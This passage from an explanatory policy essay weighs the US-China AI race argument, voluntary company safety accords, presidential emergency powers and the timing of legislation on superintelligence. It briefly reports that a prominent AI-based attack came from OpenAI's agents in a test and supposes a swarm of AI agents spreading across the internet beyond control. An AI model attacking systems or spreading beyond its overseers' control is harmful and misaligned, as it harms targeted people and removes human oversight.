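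A short timeline makes the race argument stronger. Suppose American companies are nine months ahead of Chinese ones, and whoever first builds superintelligence will gain a lasting advantage. If superintelligence is two years away, a one-year American pause would leave China three months ahead and give American companies little time to catch up. If it is 35 years away, the pause would have little effect on who builds it first. So an official who believes Coxon's dates could sincerely decide to speed up AI development.

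Trump said that "whoever wins SI wins", using his administration's new name for AI, which is short for "super intelligence" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent thinks that a continued American lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models used in cyberattacks. He told CNBC that any AI-based attack comes from Chinese models, but the most famous one of the year came from OpenAI's agents in a test.

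The case for racing depends heavily on whether the winner could control the AI it built. If it couldn't, winning would be no advantage, and the nine-month lead would be better used to make the system safe. The case also depends on whether China would keep going if America paused, and whether each side could check that the other had stopped. Sanders points to Ronald Reagan, who negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev despite their rivalry. That treaty covered missiles, which inspectors could count. Large data centres are also visible, but it is much harder to tell from outside what a company is doing with its computers.

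Governments have misjudged rivals before. Manhattan Project scientists feared that Germany would get the bomb first. By late 1944 Allied intelligence had good evidence that Germany was nowhere near one, but only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, is known to have left on moral grounds after learning this, and the work continued. In the 1960 presidential campaign John F. Kennedy warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, but satellite photographs soon showed that America was ahead. An official who hears that a rival is about to win should therefore ask what the evidence is, though these cases don't show that China is far behind in AI.

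Most Americans choose safety over a lead in AI when pollsters ask them to compare the two. The argument that the US must win the AI race still matters because the president accepts it and can veto any bill Congress passes.

### What haste favours

Companies can sign a voluntary deal much faster than legislators can pass a law, which takes months or years. A deal can also make a law less likely by persuading officials that they have dealt with the problem. After the accord, David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei signed the accord but told reporters it was only "a start".

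Defenders of voluntary deals can point out that these deals take effect at once and sometimes become law. Several AI companies began publishing safety policies voluntarily in 2023, and California's 2025 law requires large developers to publish one. The accord's deadlines also let Congress check in January whether each company has hired an auditor.

Haste also shifts power to presidents and their staff. By November Trump had created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, who is to consult groups from AI companies to religious organisations, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). The Justice Department had its own task force, whose tasks include advising on how to promote innovation "without burdensome regulation", according to National Law Review's *The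 Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). A new president can cancel a predecessor's orders, as happened to Biden's reporting rule.

Some bills would go further. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend work on a model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk", and another proposal would let the Homeland Security Secretary order a shutdown. A president could misuse such powers against a company he disliked. Emergency powers can also last longer than planned. Congress passed the Patriot Act within seven weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001. Sixteen of its provisions were supposed to expire at the end of 2005, but in 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent. It kept renewing the other two, which lapsed only in 2020.

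One argument for emergency powers is that somebody has to be able to act within hours. If a swarm of AI agents were spreading across the internet, Congress wouldn't have time to debate a response. A law can limit these powers, for instance by making an order lapse after 30 days unless a court approves it, and such limits are easier to agree on before an emergency starts.

Officials in a hurry also depend more on the companies for expertise. Most local officials in the 2023 survey felt poorly informed about AI, and Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. Under the accord, the companies are to meet regularly to develop safety standards that they will follow. They have an interest in tests their models can pass. But they also know things about their systems that nobody else does, and regulators who ignored them might write tests that measure the wrong thing. Governments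 can depend less on the companies by paying for their own experts, as Britain did with its institute.

Finally, officials who act on a disputed forecast may write rules that fit it badly. In the Sanders and Casar summary, superintelligence includes any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. A lawyer could argue that some 2026 models already do. *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes, 2026) reports that the bill's pause would apply to systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. By most estimates GPT-4 passed that mark in 2023, so a rule meant for the most dangerous future systems would also cover new versions of fairly ordinary ones. If transformative AI turned out to be decades away, the country would have given up useful products and perhaps medicines for little gain.

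In 1980 the technology scholar David Collingridge explained why waiting for better evidence doesn't solve this. While a technology is new, it is easy to control, but nobody knows what it will do. By the time its effects are known, so many people depend on it that controlling it is difficult and expensive. The EU's AI Act took 40 months from proposal to entry into force, and most of its duties began later. If Congress started on a law in January 2027 and moved at the same pace, the law would take effect in May 2030. That would be early enough if transformative AI arrives in 2045, but too late if Coxon is right about the end of 2027.

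Phil Aroneanu, who runs Irreplaceable, accepts that Congress is slow and thinks a pause would give it time to write good laws. This answers the objection to legislating in haste, but Congress would still have to pass the pause itself quickly.
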